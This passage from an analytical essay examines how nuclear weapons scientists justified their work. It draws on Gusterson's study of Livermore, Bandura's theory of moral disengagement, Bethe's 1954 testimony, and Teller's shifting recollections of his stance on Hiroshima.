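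He had expected conservatives, but more of the people he met were liberals, and some had protested against the Vietnam War. Three-quarters were active Christians, according to MIT News. When he asked why they had taken the job, they seldom mentioned politics. They talked about teamwork, the relaxed atmosphere and the equipment, and one called the place "the ultimate toy shop". A warhead designer he calls Sylvia, whose aunt had suffered radiation sickness after Hiroshima, said the work interested her but that she had joined mainly because big weapons frightened her and she wanted to see for herself what was going on.

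Gusterson also asked everyone he interviewed whether they had thought about the ethics of the work. Over and over, they told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they had thought about it and their colleagues had not. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately share a concern but each believes he is nearly alone in it. It helps explain two harsher reports that Gusterson cites in passages reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, had the impression that most employees never thought much about the morality of their work. Debra Rosenthal, who wrote about the laboratories in New Mexico, found that ethics "was never a topic of conversation". If nobody discussed ethics, King could hardly have known what his colleagues thought about it.

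In Gusterson's account, newcomers came to see the work as ethical mostly by doing it. A background investigation admitted them to a select group with secrets to keep, and the rules made them wary of anything that might look suspect, such as attending a peace meeting. One wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview. Newcomers also learned new terms. Gusterson told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in 2008 that they always called the thing they tested a "device", never a bomb, and described people as "carbonized" rather than incinerated.

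Young designers worked as apprentices until they got a nuclear test of their own. As it approached, they might work eighty hours a week and sleep on cots in their offices. Gusterson thinks that each successful test made them more confident that experts could control these weapons, and that they extended this confidence to deterrence as a whole. If so, they extended it too far, because a test showing that a bomb explodes when it should is no evidence that a frightened president will think clearly.

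Nearly all of them were sure that nobody would ever use the weapons. Some thought their work more ethical than making napalm or land mines, which actually maim people. *At Peace With The Bomb*, an essay by someone who spent a whole career in the weapons establishment, confirms that most laboratory staff considered deterrence a sufficient justification, and adds that the jobs were secure and well paid.

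Three men who had watched explosions above ground reacted very differently. One found the result "interesting" and "very spectacular". Another felt a heaviness that left him with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror, wet himself, and eventually stopped working on weapons. Gusterson uses their reactions to argue that designers need a certain abstraction to keep going, but the first man was not troubled even though he had seen and felt a real explosion.

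Gusterson's study may have missed the most secretive and most unhappy people at Livermore, because he met people who were willing to talk and met them through one another. He could not watch them at work. Most importantly, he could not compare what they believed before they joined with what they believed later. The laboratory may have taught them to trust deterrence, or they may have already trusted it when they applied. Livermore was also a settled institution in peacetime, so the findings may not apply to an emergency laboratory in 1944. The reviewer in MIT Technology Review fairly complains that Gusterson avoids judging whether the designers were right, though his restraint probably made people more willing to talk to him.

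### Bandura's theory of moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura offered a more general account of how decent people do harm. In "Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities" (1999), he started from the idea that most people hold themselves to moral standards and feel bad when they break them. They can avoid the bad feeling without giving up the standards if they describe what they are doing so that the standards do not seem to apply. He listed eight ways of doing this. Six of them bear closely on weapons work, and each has a match in something a scientist said:

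| Mechanism | How it works | A matching statement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy purpose. | A Livermore scientist said he would save millions of lives by preventing a third world war. |
| Mild language | A harmless word replaces an ugly one. | Wilson called his 1945 meeting "Impact of the Gadget". |
| Flattering comparison | Something else is worse. | A Livermore scientist said he could never work on conventional weapons, because that would be immoral. |
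| Displaced responsibility | Someone in authority made the decision. | Oppenheimer said in 1960, "It never was our decision, anyway." |
| Diffused responsibility | So many people took part that no one feels the act is his. | Oppenheimer said in 1947 that "the physicists have known sin". |
| Disregarded consequences | Attention stays away from the people harmed. | A Livermore scientist called an explosion "a very spectacular result". |

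The other two are treating victims as less than human and blaming them for what happens to them.

Bandura had experimental evidence for part of this. In 1975 he, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson asked students to choose the strength of electric shocks that they believed other people would receive for making poor decisions. Nobody actually received a shock. Students who thought the machine would deliver the average of three people's choices chose stronger shocks than those who thought they alone set the level. The result shows that sharing responsibility can loosen restraint over a few minutes in a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about a physicist who spends two years on a bomb and has plenty of time to reconsider.

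The matches in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. People at Los Alamos said "gadget" partly for secrecy, and Wilson used the word to get people to discuss whether they should go on. Taylor was quite happy to say "my bomb", and Oppenheimer's remark about the decision was true.

The difficulty is greater with moral justification. Rotblat joined the project to deter Hitler, which is a worthy purpose, so his reason fits the definition as well as anyone's. If a scientist who gives a moral reason is disengaging, and one who gives no reason is disregarding the consequences, then nothing a scientist says could count as evidence against disengagement. Bandura could answer that he was explaining how people bring themselves to commit inhumanities, acts already known to be wrong. That is reasonable, but then his theory cannot help decide whether building the bomb was one of those acts.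 Someone has to decide that first by examining the scientists' reasons.

A more useful test is whether a person would notice if his reason stopped being true. Rotblat kept checking whether Germany could build a bomb, and he asked to leave when he learned that it could not. The people who worked faster after the German surrender do badly on this test. The weapons laboratories may also do badly, since according to Gusterson they kept about as many weapons scientists after the Cold War as during it. Their staff could reply that Russia still had its missiles and still had to be deterred.

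### Teller's changing account of Hiroshima

In 1995 Bethe recalled thinking, as early as 1942, that a bomb was a terrible thing to make. But in 1954 he had testified that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan, or perhaps "a little bit before then". He may have had the thought in 1942 and then put it aside. Still, the testimony deserves more weight than the 1995 recollection, because he gave it only nine years after the war and it did not make him look good.

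Bethe's memory was more consistent about the hydrogen bomb. At the same hearing, a lawyer asked what had become of his earlier inner troubles, and Bethe said he still had them: "maybe I have done the wrong thing, but I have done it". The London Review of Books prints this admission almost word for word, without a date. The testimony shows that he had this doubt less than eighteen months after the first test and did not acquire it in old age.

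Teller's story changed much more. Wellerstein recounts that later in life Teller sometimes said he had opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. But in a July 1945 letter to Szilard, he had declined to protest and had suggested that using the bomb in combat might be for the best. The historian Robert Crease called the later version "truthy", meaning that it was the past Teller wished he'd had.

Teller's claim gets little support from the fact that he sent a copy of the letter to Oppenheimer, his director. He might have hidden his doubts to please Oppenheimer, but then he would hardly have written so openly about his guilty conscience.

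In his 2001 memoirs, Teller wrote that he could not really agree with the "earlier incarnation" of himself who had written the 1945 letter to Szilard. He now thought Szilard had been right that the bomb's makers bore a special responsibility, and Oppenheimer had been right that they knew too little about politics to have a valid opinion. He reconciled the two views by arguing that the scientists should have done a technical task well within their abilities, which was to work out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and give Truman the plan. He also withdrew his old remark that it was terrible to help the "ghost" out of its bottle, writing that this had been their job. Over fifty years he had become more critical of the bombing and less critical of having built the bomb. Both changes were convenient for him, since he had continued to build bombs.

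Teller's letter to Szilard disproves his later claim that he opposed the bombing at the time, unless he changed his mind in the following month and told nobody. It doesn't prove that he lied. He had taken Szilard's objections seriously enough to consider circulating the petition, so he may have remembered his doubts and forgotten how he resolved them. The change doesn't make his later opinion wrong either, since a person can come to a better view of what he should have done and then mistakenly remember having always held it. Historians can correct Teller because he answered Szilard in writing. Most people at Los Alamos left no such letter, so nobody can now check their later accounts of what they thought that July.
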